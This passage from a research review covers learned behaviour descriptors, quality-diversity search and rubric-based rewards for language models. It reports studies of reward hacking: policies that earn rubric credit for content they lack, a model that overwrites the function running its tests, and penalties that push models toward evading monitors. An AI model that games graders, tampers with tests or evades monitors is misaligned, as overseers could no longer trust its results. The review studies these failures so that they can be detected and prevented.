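The learned descriptor nearly matches the hand-designed one when every solution found is counted. The final archive is a stricter test of the descriptor, because it keeps only one solution per learned cell and so loses solutions wherever the descriptor puts different positions in the same cell. In the maze, the learned descriptor did only slightly better on this test than AURORA, which uses no answers.

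Both tasks also suited the method. The arm's features were sines and cosines of its accumulated joint angles, and its tip position is a weighted sum of these. The maze features listed the robot's position at every step, so the final position was already among the roughly 500 numbers. Two hundred answers may still have been too few to identify it.

On the arm, final coverage fell from 59.9% to 34.1% when all the questions were asked at the start instead of being spread over the search. Early solutions are random and mostly poor, so a descriptor fitted to them may not suit the better solutions found later.

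The third task was to generate varied images with Stable Diffusion. The 10,000 answers came from DreamSim, a model of image similarity trained on about 20,000 triplets that people had labeled, so human judgment guided the search only indirectly. People then evaluated the results, with 50 raters per prompt. They found the images more varied than the best of an equal number of ordinary samples 66.7% of the time, and less varied 24.8% of the time. They also preferred the new images by 58.4% to 31.9%. But for a prompt about an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most raters found the new images more varied while more than half preferred the less varied ones, so raters don't always prefer the images they find more varied.

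### Learning from recordings without ready-made features

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, set a harder problem. Their network had to learn a descriptor from the recorded trajectories of four simulated robots. The evaluator picks both the most similar and the most different pair among three runs. If runs 1 and 2 are the most similar pair and runs 1 and 3 the most different, training raises

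P = exp(λ·s₁₂) / (exp(λ·s₁₂) + exp(λ·s₁₃))

where s₁₂ is the similarity of the first two descriptors and λ sets how much a given gap counts. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with similarities in place of rewards. If λ = 2 and the similarities are 0.9 and 0.4, P is about 73%.

Despite the paper's title, the answers to all 25,000 questions came from a formula, not from people. The formula compared how long each foot had touched the ground. The table shows how often the learned descriptor identified both pairs correctly (guessing would succeed 17% of the time), and its search score as a share of the foot-contact descriptor's score. The score is the total quality of the policies in a foot-contact archive.

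| Robot | Both pairs correct: learned from answers / autoencoder | Share of hand-designed score: learned from answers / autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 56% / 17% | 33% / 29% |
| Walker2D | 66% / 25% | 50% / 30% |
| Ant | 72% / 37% | 35% / 3% |
| Humanoid | 31% / 25% | 48% / 40% |

The answers helped, most on Ant. But even with 25,000 perfectly consistent answers, the search got only a third to a half of the way to the hand-designed score. Wang and colleagues list the number of questions as a limitation. More accurate descriptors also didn't always lead to better searches. On HalfCheetah, a simpler version of the method identified both pairs only 35% of the time but reached 54% of the hand-designed score.

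### Features first, reward second

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the idea most relevant to reward models by learning the description from similarity questions before fitting a reward to it. A person sees three robot trajectories and picks the two most alike. A network φ learns to compress each trajectory into six numbers, so that the two trajectories picked have closer numbers than the third. The researchers then freeze φ and train a reward network on top of it, using ordinary comparisons of which trajectory is better.

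They first tried this with simulated people in two environments. One was a small grid world. In the other, a robot arm worked near a laptop and a person, and each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers. The simulated people cared about only four features, such as the height of the arm above the table and whether it held objects upright. The researchers compared φ with several alternatives:

- **Features learned from preferences:** the network learned from the same number of questions about which trajectory was better, answered by one, ten or 50 simulated people.
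- **Features learned from recordings:** a variational autoencoder compressed the trajectories without any answers.
- **No earlier learning:** the network started with random weights.

Each method then had to learn 20 new preferences, each from 10 to 190 comparisons. With 1,000 similarity questions, φ predicted these preferences more accurately than any alternative in both environments, and it captured the four true features best. With only 100 questions about the arm, its predictions were no better than chance.

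The random network often did better than the networks trained on earlier preferences. Because Bobu and colleagues let all the alternatives keep adjusting their features, the random network was in effect learning features and reward together from the new comparisons. They suggest that the other networks had learned features that correlated with the earlier preferences but didn't cause them, and that starting with the wrong features was worse than starting with random ones. Tien and colleagues' spinning arm had the same kind of fault.

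Ten real people, most with technical backgrounds, then took part. Each answered 100 similarity questions about the arm and 100 questions about which trajectory was better. The researchers used all 1,000 similarity answers to train a shared φ. Only two features mattered this time, height above the table and distance from the laptop. The learned φ was twice as predictive of them as a random network's features. It also led to significantly more accurate predictions of people's preferences (p = 0.025), including when the researchers left a person's own similarity answers out of the training data (p = 0.043). The improvement was much smaller than in the simulations.

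The study with real people doesn't show whether similarity questions were the best use of their time, because the method with φ had 1,000 extra human answers and the random network had none. Only the simulations compared similarity questions with an equal number of preference questions, and the simulated people never misjudged a similarity. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that explaining the two features to participants beforehand almost engineered the way they thought about the task.

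*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) uses the same order for rewards meant to carry over between robots with different bodies. It learns a representation from triplets, freezes it, and then computes the reward from it.

### Describing the differences in words

People can often name a difference they care about, such as whether a story is romance or horror, but can't write a formula for it. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used a language model to measure such differences. For opinion pieces about eating vegetables, they asked the model whether each text was positive or negative. The probabilities of the two words gave the text's position on a scale, which the researchers divided into 20 cells. They made the cells narrower near the ends because equal steps in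 probability didn't correspond to equal changes in what readers noticed. A second prompt measured quality with a yes-or-no question, and MAP-Elites kept the best text in each cell.

The other tests used short stories about a spy and a politician, sorted by genre, ending or both, and poems sorted into five genres and five tones. In the opinion and story tests, this search filled significantly more cells than methods that sampled from fixed examples or kept only the highest-quality texts. On the poems, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge, it reached a total quality score of 130, compared with 76 for poems written without instructions about genre or tone.

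The advantage was much smaller in human ratings. Six raters (the paper's authors and some colleagues) scored texts from 1 to 5 and sorted them into three categories, without knowing which method had produced them. On a combined measure of quality and variety, the search scored 0.772 and reusing a fixed prompt with three examples scored 0.767. Texts from the fixed prompt had a higher average quality, at 4.1 against 3.9. With only three categories, the human measure could have missed finer variety that the 20 cells captured, but the ratings don't show that this finer variety meant much to readers.

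The AI agreed with a human rater's category for a text 73% of the time, as often as two human raters agreed with each other. When both raters agreed, the AI matched them 82% of the time, and this rose to 95% when they agreed that the text wasn't neutral. Part of the disagreement came from an arbitrary cutoff. The researchers counted only the two middle cells as neutral, but some raters also found texts from cells farther out neutral.

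Agreement was weaker in two cases. First, giving the AI judge worked examples made its genre labels worse. On small sets of stories, agreement was 80% without examples, but 50%, 67% and 57% with two, four and eight examples. People still rated the stories from the runs with four or eight examples more highly, so better stories were not necessarily in the right cells.

The second was quality, where human ratings rose with the AI's score over most of its range but showed no relationship to it among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking. This may have happened to quality because the search maximizes the quality score but not the genre score.

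Aleph Alpha's *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes an earlier version that used similarity itself as the reward. It scored movie reviews by how close they were, in a language model's embedding space, to the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". After 500 iterations, the highest-scoring review in one cell nearly repeated the phrase, reading "This is review for the movie Die Hard." In later tests by Bradley and colleagues, replacing embedding distance with the question prompts raised human quality ratings in all four versions of the search they compared.

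A judge guided by prompts also measures only what the prompts ask about. When the descriptor recorded whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two interacted. Bradley and colleagues suggest asking a language model to propose other attributes readers might care about.

### Letting the model choose the attributes

*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, 2026) does something similar for robot arms. GPT-4o is given a task in plain words and a list of available measurements. It proposes four moments in a run, such as the first contact with a mug, and four quantities to measure at each moment, such as the gripper's position. Each of the resulting 16 descriptors has its own archive. GPT-4o also writes the quality measure and the test of success.

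The researchers judged the results with their own success test and descriptor for each task. The table gives the average number of different successful solutions by these measures over five attempts.

| Task | One descriptor written by the researchers | One descriptor written by GPT-4o | 16 descriptors written by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp a mug | 5.8 | 140.5 | 375.5 |
| Open a drawer | 113.2 | 97.0 | 334.4 |
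| Turn on a tap | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Slide a mug | 109.8 | 137.6 | 140.6 |

The researchers' descriptor lost even by its own standard. Garrabé and colleagues explain that it separates finished solutions well but does little to guide the search early on, and they expect it to catch up in longer runs. They didn't test 16 descriptors written by people, so the gains may come from using many descriptors more than from GPT-4o's choices. GPT-4o's descriptors also can't distinguish a gentle pull on a drawer from a violent one that passes through the same positions, because the list of measurements contains no forces and each descriptor covers a single moment.

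*EliteReplay* (2026) applies this approach to training language models. A separate model describes the strategy of each verified database query in one sentence, then builds a vocabulary of strategies from these descriptions and assigns new queries to them. It is instructed to describe the structure of the computation and never the wording or formatting. This is a sensible way to keep the descriptor free of the surface features that reward models tend to overvalue, provided the labeling model follows the instruction.

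AI judges can also be bad at placing items. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-VL rate images on attributes such as style and amount of detail, and found both models too inconsistent to guide the search. They put some images in the wrong cells and separated others that looked alike. Current models are much stronger and may do better. The paper also found that choosing suitable attributes for such an open-ended task was a burden on the user.

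### Differences the judge can't perceive

A similarity judge who misses a difference can train the descriptor to ignore it. Suppose the judge sees only camera pictures of three rooms: one clean, one with its dirt hidden under the rug, and one visibly dirty. The judge will honestly pick the first two as the most alike. The triplet loss will then pull their descriptors together, which trains the descriptor to treat cleaning and hiding dirt as the same behavior.

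This problem is worse if the descriptor is frozen before anyone fits a reward, as in the experiments of Bobu and colleagues, where freezing gave the best results. If a later judge lifts the rug, a reward model trained on the full recording can learn from the new comparisons, but one trained on the frozen descriptor may have almost nothing to learn from. Freezing protects the features from accidental correlations in the preference data, but it also preserves the first judge's oversights.

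Random mistakes are less of a problem. When Ding and colleagues reversed 5% of the simulated answers on the arm task, final coverage hardly changed, at 58.7%. Reversing 20% reduced it to 37.9%, which was still better than asking all the questions at the start with no mistakes. But when a patch of dirt is hidden from the camera, every judge who relies on that camera errs in the same direction, so more answers wouldn't correct the error.

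Real judges have such limits. Some of Bobu and colleagues' participants judged the same trajectories differently depending on the viewing angle. For a prompt about a city center, Ding and colleagues' search produced day and night scenes but little other visible variety. They think this is likely because DreamSim doesn't generalize well to the different ways cityscapes can look.

### Are similarity questions easier to answer well?

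The main reply is that people can judge similarity more easily than quality. A reader who can't tell whether either of two proofs is valid may still notice that only one uses induction. Wang and colleagues argue that even experts struggle to define a good descriptor for a complex game such as StarCraft, but players can tell which two partners behave alike.

Bobu and colleagues cite older research showing that people are better at relative judgments than at absolute ones. This supports asking people to compare three runs rather than rate similarity, but it doesn't favor similarity questions over preference questions, because "which is better?" is also a relative question. Their simulations are stronger evidence for similarity questions, which taught better features than the same number of preference questions. Both kinds of question were equally easy for the simulated people to answer, so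 the advantage came from the information in the answers.

The human ratings collected by Bradley and colleagues are suggestive at best. Two raters' quality scores differed by two or three points out of five for about a fifth of the texts, but the raters also disagreed about the category of 27%. Some of Bobu and colleagues' participants found it hard to say which trajectories were most alike when both features changed at once. If one arm movement matches a second in height and a third in distance from the laptop, the answer depends on which feature the person considers more important, which is already a value judgment. Bobu and colleagues therefore doubt that similarity answers are entirely free of preferences.

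The study's participants answered both kinds of question, but the study didn't compare their error rates on the two. Such a comparison would have to include runs with hard-to-see differences, because even if people generally find similarity easier to judge, that wouldn't help them notice hidden differences.

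## Do rubrics for language models resist gaming?

Bradley and colleagues used prompts to sort poems by genre and did not treat any genre as better than another. Rubrics for training language models are hand-designed descriptors built from similar prompts, but a response earns more reward for each criterion it meets.

### From checklist to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide the weighted sum of the criteria by the total weight, so that the reward runs from 0 to 1:

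r = Σ wₖ·cₖ / Σ wₖ

Here cₖ is 1 if the grader, a language model, judges that the response meets criterion k, and 0 if not. The weight wₖ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for criteria about avoiding a common mistake.

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever, and the rubric has six criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
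| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Does not suggest aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions fluids | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions light clothing | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the temperature of the room | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.61** | **0.68** |

The long answer scores higher, although it leaves out what the parent most needs to know. Six yes-or-no criteria also allow only 64 different descriptions. A false claim about what causes fevers would not change either reward.

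Automatic checks work well as rewards in math and code, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one. Developers adopted rubrics for tasks that have no such check, such as giving medical advice. Ordinary reward models can score this advice, but Gunjal and colleagues object that these models need many comparisons and tend to learn superficial features such as length. A rubric states in words what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, so people can read and correct it.

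Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. Stronger models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. The alternative was a judge that gave each response a single overall score from 1 to 10. Rubrics produced relative gains over this judge of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

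These gains came from the best version, in which the judge read the whole checklist and then gave one overall score, not from the weighted sum. The reference answers also explain much of the improvement. In a separate test on HealthBench, training reached 23.9% with a plain overall score, 31.7% when the judge giving that score also saw the reference answer, and 35.9% with rubrics written from the reference answer. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have appeared to improve. The GPQA result avoids this problem because each question has a known answer.

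### When the grader misreads the criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric can fail. The grader may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, which makes the description φ wrong. Or the grader may apply every criterion correctly, but φ is incomplete because the criteria leave out something important.

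To study grader errors, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses but was not used for training. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

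Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training grader credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%.

| Training grader | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
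| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress in medicine was false. This share still rose by about 25 points with larger policies of 14 or 32 billion parameters. The graders also differed on HealthBench, where the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain.

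The grader errors were of three types: accepting only part of a requirement that had several parts (36%), treating something as stated when the response only implied it (35%), and accepting a related topic or idea in place of the specific claim (29%). The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reproduce such gaming by giving a grader known biases.

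Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested more directly whether credit depends on content. In one example, a criterion requires the policy to ask where a patient lives. The policy only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader credits it anyway. To see how common this is, they took 1,000 responses from training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, they still credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content reduced the share of criteria still credited by only about 11 points more than removing generic statements did.

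The errors attributed to the strong grader are harder to interpret, because when the panel rejects something that the strong grader credits, the panel may be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgments per field. On a 100-point measure of agreement, the strong grader scored 80 in both fields, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

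Because running three large models at every check is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and then measure how probable the same policy finds those responses without the rubric:

Δ = average of log P(response | prompt) − log P(response | prompt and rubric), per token

Δ rises toward zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric rewards even when it isn't given the rubric. With the weak grader, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score while the training reward kept rising, so a developer could use Δ to decide when to stop training. But Δ compares the policy only with its own behavior when given the rubric, so it can miss changes in qualities that the rubric leaves out. With the strong grader, Δ kept improving until the end of training, even though the answers were getting worse in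 other ways.

### When the criteria leave out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical policy with the one trained using the strong grader. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

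| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the criteria mostly rewarded answers for including things. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the grader had to check. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalized faults, such as false statements or forbidden content, had 8.6%. Listing ten facts that an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone.

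Training raised the weighted share of inclusion criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for fault criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Conciseness was much like an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the policy could become less concise without losing reward.

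This explanation rests on correlations. As answers to a prompt met more inclusion criteria, they also grew longer and contained more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false did not rise, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. The explanation also fits the results on HealthBench, where fault criteria have 22.5% of the weight and the reversal was weaker. Excluding ties, the judges without a rubric preferred the original policy on 57% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 82% of the medical prompts. The two sets differ in other ways too, and nobody has yet retrained with only the balance of criteria changed.

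Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one policy per setting and relied on AI judges. Even the judges without a rubric had instructions that favored the original policy. They were instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice. A reader who cares mostly about completeness could reasonably discount the drop in conciseness, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss.

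A stronger grader also reduced this kind of harm. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points with the weak grader and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 points with the weak grader and about 0.3 points with the strong one.

### Is the weighted sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a different explanation. The long answer in the fever example could offset the missing urgent advice with four minor points only because the reward adds the criteria together. The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria.

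If urgent care and aspirin form one group and the four home-care tips form another, the short answer's reward stays at 0.61, while the long answer's drops from 0.68 to 0.39 because it gets credit only for the tips. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit for errors such as delaying urgent care.

The problem with the weighted sum appears even before training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Under ProRubric, the first edit raised the reward by 2.2 points and the second lowered it by the same amount.

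They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, with three runs for each kind of reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the results for coverage, using HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, and for appropriateness, using a separate set of physicians' criteria about whether the answer gets the main decision right.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
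| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so missing criteria can't explain the whole loss. Shortening the answers recovered almost nothing. ProRubric still leaves about 60% of the loss. Credit from different groups adds up, so extra material still earns reward, and ProRubric's answers averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Two other judging setups, which used no rubric, disagreed about whether ProRubric's answers were better than the untrained model's.

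The grouped versions also differ in more than arithmetic, because the grader gives one verdict for a whole group instead of separate verdicts that a formula then combines. Part of the improvement may come from the grader considering more of the answer at once. This would explain why a single overall score, which has no all-or-nothing rule, did as well as ProRubric.

Simple imitation, which meant fine-tuning the same model on example responses from the rubric dataset, did better still on two medical measures. Its appropriateness score was 66.3, above the untrained model's, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's (35.1 against 34.7). But it lost more on other tests, dropping over 5 points each on a medical exam and GPQA-Diamond.

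The effect of the weighted sum varies by field. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The paper does not explain the increase.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. If "well organized" appears in thousands of rubrics, a policy can earn that credit by opening each answer with a tidy list. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

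The study trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' responses to new prompts. When no rubric criteria were dropped during training, Claude's score for the largest model in science fell 21.5 points from its peak. When half the criteria were dropped, it fell 16.4 points, about three-quarters as much.

The table gives averages for the largest model between steps 400 and 600.

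| Measure | Science: no dropout / 50% dropout | Medicine: no dropout / 50% dropout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet's score | 50.4 / 57.4 | 28.2 / 30.1 |
| Criteria that the training grader credited and Sonnet rejected | 37.3% / 29.5% | 40.4% / 37.2% |

Dropout mainly slows the decline and has little effect on the best score. In science, the best score was 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with it. A developer who could recognize the peak and stop there would do better without dropout than one who used dropout and kept training. In the medical test, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

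The method also can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks. If training drops each criterion with probability f, the expected difference between two responses' weighted totals is 1 − f times the original difference, so the same response still comes out ahead on average. Dropout adds noise, especially when the difference depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise makes narrow shortcuts harder to learn, but they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

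Almost all of these results come from single runs. The exception is a medium-sized medical model, for which two runs with 50% dropout averaged 26.2 and 23.1. The run without dropout averaged 23.2, so the reported 3-point gain depends on which dropout run one counts. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together. If a rubric states the same requirement twice and training independently drops each version half the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Dropping them as a pair raises that to half the time. Dropping similar criteria together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, but each gain is smaller than the difference between the two identical medical runs.

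### Demanding evidence for each criterion

Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric aims to stop responses from getting credit for missing content. For each criterion, the grader scores whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three scores, so a response that scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.1.

The rubric also adapts as the policy learns. After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often and rewords vague criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts new wording only if it makes the grader agree more closely with a panel of reference judges on held-out responses, and if a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

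MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points across three models compared with ordinary training under a fixed judge. On the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, the gain was 2.5 to 3.2 points. Much of this advantage disappears when MetaRubric is compared with a better training algorithm, Dr. GRPO. With the smallest Qwen model, ordinary training scored 10.6 on HealthBench-Hard, MetaRubric 13.0 and Dr. GRPO 13.3. Each result comes from one run. The benchmarks measure answer quality, not how often the grader still credits missing content.

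Fan and Yoon also retrained the model from scratch with MetaRubric's final rubric, kept fixed throughout. It scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. If repeated runs confirm this, the benefit comes from adjusting the rubric during training, and developers can't get it by reusing the finished rubric.

Some criteria don't need a language model's judgment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model find a value in the response, such as a time or a number, without seeing the correct value. A program then compares the two. If the response fails an essential criterion, the whole reward is zero, so extra details can't compensate. Across 15 tests of language models that also read images, the average score was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with rewards based on automatic checks of the whole task. Audits also found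 less unearned credit. The method is less useful for advice about a feverish baby, where few criteria involve a value that a program can compare.

### Writing better criteria

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rubric mainly needs to tell the best responses apart. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy, ideal training multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original policy's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, about 63% of responses after training come from the original top tenth, and less than 1% come from the bottom half. Ranking mistakes therefore have very little effect among poor responses but can ruin the result among the best ones.

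The paper's theorem assumes that two equally good responses to a prompt always get the same reward. It therefore doesn't apply to graders that favor longer answers of the same quality, and this bias is one of the main problems in practice.

Zhang and colleagues refine a rubric by collecting responses from strong models and taking the two that score highest under the current criteria. GPT-4.1 identifies what distinguishes the two and revises the rubric to include it, and the process repeats. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the resulting rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

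| Rubric used in training | Share of medical comparisons won |
| --- | --- |
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 22.4% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent responses | 26.5% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent responses | 31.4% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent responses | 34.4% |

Zhang and colleagues also report that better and more varied examples reduced reward hacking in longer training runs. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so these comparisons would miss any fault that it overlooks in both roles. Scores on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

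Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing criteria before training starts. In their system, RubricArmor, one model writes a response meant to pass every criterion despite a serious fault. If the grader gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the faulty response now loses credit and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia, and the revised rubric checks for that mistake.

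After at most seven rounds, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for rubrics refined by the method from *Chasing the Tail*. It was important for the attacking model to write out an actual faulty response, since accuracy was only 71.7% when it just described possible faults. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from longer checklists.

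In later training with three policies, RubricArmor had the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure that adjusted for length or style. This suggests that the policies were not simply writing longer or more heavily formatted answers, but it is only indirect evidence about gaming. The system stops attacking a rubric after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision, whereas a policy in training can keep trying new responses for thousands of steps.

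## How can one find out what a description misses?

RubricArmor needs a separate judge to confirm each fault it finds, because the grader has already missed that fault. Finding what any other description misses also requires information from outside it.

### Keeping a measurement out of training

Suppose a measurement M is the sum of a policy's true quality Q and an error E, and that across untrained policies Q and E are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance. If a developer selects policies whose M is 4 points above average, their quality will on average be only 2 points above average, and error will account for the other 2. The measurement hasn't changed, but selecting for high M favors errors that raise M as well as real quality.

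A second measurement that played no part in the selection, and whose errors are unrelated to the first measurement's errors, would on average correctly put these policies 2 points above average. If the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second measurement would put the policies 3.6 points above average and hide most of the overestimate.

Some of the earlier comparisons used a second space of this kind. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the judges preferred the untrained medical policy once they stopped using the rubric. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis scored AutoQD's archives in a hand-designed space as well as by their own measure of similarity.

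Another judge may miss the same things as the judge used in training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the small language model Qwen3-4B on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests. A larger model, Qwen3 235B, judged each answer, and answers it flagged as cheating lost reward. Over three training runs, this judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and that of three other judges with no role in the training fell by 30% to 34%. Wong and colleagues suggest that the judges or their prompts may simply have been too weak. Checking different information, such as the results from a protected copy of the original tests, would be safer than having another model read the same text.

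They also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. Passing the tests earned 3 points, compiling earned 0.5, and a flagged answer lost 3. With the 90% monitor, cheating therefore earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and earned an average of 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Because the errors were random, the policy could not learn a style of cheating that escaped the penalty.

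The main drawback of holding a measurement back is that it can't correct the policy. If the tests have a loophole and nothing in the reward penalizes using it, the policy will probably learn to use it. Using the measurement only lightly doesn't solve this problem, since small or rare penalties failed to suppress cheating in these experiments. Strong penalties suppressed more cheating but increased the incentive to evade the monitor. With the strongest graded penalty on a probe's reading, 40% of runs ended with a policy that produced only wrong answers.

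Even a measurement that never enters the reward becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions. The version they keep is likely to have scored well partly by luck, like the solution kept in a MAP-Elites cell.

### Searching a second descriptor space

A held-out measurement checks only what the policy already does. An auditor can also use quality-diversity (QD) search to look for behavior that the reward model would overrate, before a policy learns it:

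1. Choose descriptors that the reward model does not receive and training has not rewarded.
2. Run MAP-Elites over these descriptors, using the reward model's score as the measure of quality.
3. Have people watch the policy in each cell, or check it with a test that doesn't depend on the reward model.
4. Inspect the cells where the score is high and the behavior is bad.
5. Add the missing feature or new comparisons, retrain the reward model, and search again.

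The numbers in the following grid are invented. The reward model scores a vacuum robot from 0 to 10 using camera pictures of the room. The auditor lifts the rug and counts collisions with furniture. Each entry is the highest score the search found.

| Patches under the rug | No collisions | 1 to 5 collisions | More than 5 collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.1 | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| 1 to 4 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
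| 5 or more | 9.4 | 8.6 | Empty |

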